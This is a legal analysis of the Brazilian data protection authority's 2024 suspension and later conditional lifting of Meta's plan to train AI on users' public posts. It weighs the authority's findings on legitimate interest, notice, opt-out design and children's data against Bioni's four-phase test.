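In May 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on its Brazilian blog that it could use people's publicly shared content for its generative AI features. The company said this included "public posts or photos and their captions" (Fortune, 2024). The new privacy policy took effect on 26 June in Brazil, which had 102 million active Facebook users. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

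The consumer institute Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD on the day the policy took effect. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using personal data for this training. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reported that Meta had five working days to prove it had complied and faced a fine of R$50,000 (about 9,000 US dollars) for each day it did not. The order's findings were provisional because it was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can impose during an inspection when it sees an imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to undo.

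Meta asked the ANPD's board to reconsider. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, which summarises all three decisions, the board refused on 10 July because Meta had listed protective measures without giving a start date or showing that any were in place. But it gave Meta five more working days to certify that the training had stopped. On 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan, the board let it resume training on adults' data. The ban on using the data of anyone under 18 stayed in force, and the inspection continued.

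### The July findings by phase

The ANPD did not use Bioni's four phases, but its findings fit them well.

The ANPD's most far-reaching objection was that Meta might be processing sensitive data, for which legitimate interest is unavailable however the interests are weighed. Public posts, photos and videos can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexual preferences. Better notice would not fix this, and the same objection would apply to almost any large collection of posts. It is also hard to apply consistently. A photo of a wedding or a street march suggests something about the people in it, and if every possible inference made data sensitive, very little on a social network would count as ordinary data. A narrower rule could treat data as sensitive only when a post states such a fact openly or the developer tries to infer it. The ANPD has not yet had to choose between the broad and narrow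 rules, because in July it needed only to find a risk.

Meta's policy also cited the legitimate interests of the company, its users and third parties together. This wording is a good example of why Mendonça and colleagues had asked the ANPD in 2023 to make controllers justify each kind of third-party interest separately.

Director Miriam Wimmer, whose vote the board adopted, found strong indications that Meta had not respected the principles of purpose and necessity. The Future of Privacy Forum gives no separate reasoning for these two findings, although developers of general-purpose models have difficulty passing either phase.

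The ANPD gave fuller reasons on expectations. It reasoned that people had posted mainly to keep in touch with family and friends, many of them long before the policy changed, so they could not reasonably have expected Meta to train a model on their posts. Meta could reply that it used only public posts, which strangers could already read. That is a fair point about secrecy but a weaker one about expectations, since someone who lets strangers read a post does not necessarily expect a company to build a product from it. The ANPD did not address whether it matters if the data came from Meta's own platforms or elsewhere on the web.

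With this finding, the ANPD in practice also rejected the disputed literal reading of article 10. It took the duty to respect expectations from item II but applied it to a company promoting its own activities, which is a purpose under item I. A provisional order is not strong authority, but this one supports Bioni on the point that matters most for AI developers.

The remaining findings concern safeguards. Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting Meta's online privacy centre. Meta had told its European users by e-mail and in its apps, so it could have notified Brazilians individually too. Brazilians who wanted to opt out also had to go through eight steps to reach the form, while Europeans did not. When the ANPD examined WhatsApp's privacy policy in 2021, it had already recommended that Meta display information about users' rights prominently in the policy itself.

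### The note Bioni signed

On the day the ANPD announced the suspension, Bioni and his co-directors Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli signed Data Privacy Brasil's public note supporting it, *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) ("The ANPD's decision against Meta is right"). They were opposing a company that, as Facebook, had helped fund the project behind the 2021 report.

They call the suspension legally well founded and an important precedent. They quote with approval Wimmer's conclusion that legitimate interest probably can't justify Meta's training, whether because of sensitive data, people's expectations, or the principles of purpose and necessity. They also welcome the finding that the eight steps were a "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from a choice. They consider such a complicated procedure a substantial limit on basic rights.

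Their own criticism is that using social media data for a completely different purpose, without clear, broad and specific communication from Meta, is a substantial violation of data protection rules. They do not say that legitimate interest can never support AI training. They hope that Meta will change its policies as the ANPD recommended, which suggests they think the training could be lawful under different policies.

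However, they would not necessarily accept training just because Meta announced it properly, since they endorse Wimmer's point about sensitive data, which does not depend on notice. The note is compatible with either of two views. Legitimate interest might cover adults' ordinary data under strict conditions but not their posts about health or religion, or a company might be unable to separate the two well enough to rely on legitimate interest at all.

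The three directors signed it eight weeks before the ANPD let Meta resume, so it can't count as approval of the August terms.

### The August terms against Bioni's test

The ANPD's August decision describes the main commitments in Meta's compliance plan but does not give the full plan. The table lists these commitments beside the July findings. The sorting by phase is inferred from Bioni's test.

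| Phase | Provisional finding in July | What changed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Posts may contain sensitive data; strong signs of a breach of the purpose principle | Meta will explain its purposes more clearly |
| Necessity | Strong signs of a breach of the necessity principle | Meta will pseudonymise data in the pre-training phase |
| Balancing | Users could not have expected the training; Meta had not shown that it served children's best interests | Meta may not use data of people under 18 |
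| Safeguards | No direct notice to Brazilian users; eight steps to the opt-out form | Meta will notify users by e-mail and app at least 30 days ahead, simplify the form, open it to non-users and guard against re-identification |

Most of the changes are safeguards. The 30 days' notice is a gain under Bioni's approach because people can object before their posts enter the model, while an objection still works. But the e-mails reach only people with accounts. Someone without an account can use the form, but has to find out about it some other way. The ANPD accepted that the new opt-out took "fewer clicks", but did not set a general standard for how easy an opt-out must be.

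The earlier phases changed much less. Pseudonymisation reduces the harm that training could do, but it does not reduce the number of posts Meta uses, and the ANPD described no limit on that number. A post can still reveal its writer's faith or health, and Meta still holds the accounts the posts came from. Notice can change what people expect to happen to posts they write afterwards. Someone who posted ten years earlier still could not have foreseen the training, although notice gives that person a chance to opt out.

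These terms would not be enough to establish legitimate interest under Bioni's test. Safeguards can decide a close balancing test, but they can't make a vague purpose specific or show that the data are necessary. The ANPD's decision does not conflict with this, because to lift a preventive measure it only had to be satisfied that the urgent risk of harm had gone. It expressly left open whether legitimate interest can support this training, and said it would examine that in the inspection.

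The August decision also left unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian users' posts by the time the ANPD suspended the policy, which had been in force for six days. Nor did it make clear what would happen to any data already used.

### Children's data

The ANPD was strictest about children. In July it found that Meta had not explained in its policy how AI training would benefit children and adolescents, or included any measures to reduce the risks to them. Under the ANPD's guide, a controller must document what it considered to be the child's best interest, how it weighed that against its own interest, and why the impact on children is not disproportionate.

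Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024) refers to the organisation's June report on AI developers' use of Brazilian children's personal photos. In their July note, Bioni and his co-directors write that children risk serious harm without firmer commitments to keep their data out of training, and that nobody should exploit children commercially.

Data Privacy Brasil had for some time been stricter than the ANPD about children's data. In 2022 the ANPD asked which legal bases should apply to such data. Data Privacy Brasil and a children's rights commission of the São Paulo bar association answered that only the bases in article 11 should apply, which would exclude legitimate interest and treat all children's data much like sensitive data. The ANPD decided otherwise. Mendonça and colleagues restated the position in the last chapter of their 2023 submission,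 which Data Privacy Brasil published but Bioni did not write.

Mendonça and her co-authors disagree with the ANPD about when to consider the child's best interest. The ANPD considers it within the balancing. Citing Caitlin Mulholland and Mariana Palmeira, they treat it as a filter that comes before the test, so that a company's interest cannot prevail. They also respond to the concern that controllers would have no workable legal basis. Article 11 allows the use of data to prevent fraud and protect the data subject's security, and in their view this would cover the shopping centre's cameras in the ANPD's example.

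That answer works for cameras but not for AI training. No exception in article 11 describes a company training a commercial model, so on this view Meta would need consent. They may well want this result, though they were not writing about AI.

Since the ANPD had already decided against them, they also proposed fallback conditions. The ANPD's loose criteria would become firm requirements, so the controller would need a direct relationship with the child and would have to use the data in a way that protects or benefits the child. It could rely on legitimate interest only if no other legal basis fitted, and it would have to prepare a children's rights impact assessment, a legitimate interest test and a data protection impact report. If the legitimate interest test were inconclusive, the controller could not rely on legitimate interest.

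Meta would struggle to meet even these conditions, especially for a baby in a parent's photo, who has no relationship with the company.

Such photos also make the August ban difficult to carry out. Meta can exclude the accounts of users who have given an age under 18, but children also appear in adults' posts, and the decision does not specify how Meta must find them. In a planning note for its 2026 and 2027 inspections, the ANPD (2025) says its work on AI models covers children's publicly available data as well as data that children made public themselves. This suggests that the ban is meant to cover photos posted by adults too.

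### Meta's answer and the case for consent

Meta said it was disappointed by the suspension and called it a step backwards for innovation and competitiveness, according to Congresso em Foco. Innovation is a legitimate interest that the balancing should take into account. But it does not answer the objection that Meta had not told Brazilians about the training, especially when it had told Europeans.

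A better defence is that Meta used only public material and let people refuse. The ANPD, quoted in Fortune, replied that there were "excessive and unjustified obstacles" to opting out. That objection became much weaker once Meta agreed to simplify the form. The remaining dispute is whether an opt-out is enough or Meta should have to ask first.

Since the 2015 consultation on the bill, industry groups such as Brasscom have argued against asking for consent first. AI training makes asking harder in practice, because a developer can't ask people it can't contact, and one user's consent doesn't cover friends in the same photo.

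The case for consent is strongest where the data are sensitive, since article 11 then requires specific consent unless a narrow exception applies. It is also stronger against a platform than against a developer that copies pages from the open web, because Meta can ask its users directly and treat silence as refusal instead of agreement. For ordinary data the case is weaker, because the LGPD gives consent no priority over the other legal bases. Requiring Meta to ask in every case would therefore mean changing the law, unless supporters of that rule can show that sensitive data can't be separated from the rest.

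The consultation on AI summarised in the ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* (2025) did not settle this, since respondents disagreed even about necessity. The replies ran to more than two thousand pages, according to BrownPipe, a data protection vendor. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the consultation centred on article 20, which gives people the right to ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated means. It is therefore a limited guide to how the ANPD will rule on legitimate interest.

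According to Idec, Meta suspended the same plan in the European Union in 2024 after the privacy group noyb filed complaints and Meta made a commitment to the Irish data protection authority. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis and refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

### An unfinished inspection

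The inspection has moved slowly. In *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento*, the ANPD's report on its enforcement work, Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) list the Meta case among 35 inspections opened between July 2023 and June 2025. In a preliminary review of its results in its planning note, the ANPD reported that preventive measures had stopped the use of children's data to train AI models, but it did not report a decision on whether legitimate interest can support training on adults' data. It is unclear whether the ANPD has reached one since then.

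Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, asked to join the inspection, and the ANPD (2025) used their requests to propose general rules. Under these rules, an organisation with relevant expertise may contribute to an inspection, but normally only once and within 40 working days of being admitted. It sees only the public documents, and the company can withhold trade secrets. This gives civil society some of the role that Bioni's fourth phase is meant to secure. But if the ANPD keeps Meta's legitimate interest test confidential, these groups will have to criticise Meta's reasoning without reading it.

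Their role matters because few individuals complain. Mendes and colleagues count only 20 admissible petitions against Facebook's Brazilian company in two years, on any subject. The ANPD rejected about 43% of all petitions from data subjects, most often because the person had not shown that they had contacted the company first. An opt-out that depends on people noticing it and persisting is likely to protect only a small share of Meta's users.

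The ANPD's plan for 2026 and 2027 includes 20 enforcement activities on emerging technologies, with generative AI as a particular concern, and five on secondary uses of data that are incompatible with the original purpose. It is still working on AI rules. In a separate dispute, a court injunction stopped Meta from training AI on news content, as Alvarenga (2026) reported in *Seu Direito Digital* in November 2026. In September 2026, an ANPD official quoted by Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, described AI as a priority whatever happens to the AI bills in Congress. Those bills were still pending at the time, so for now the legal basis for training still has to be decided under the LGPD.
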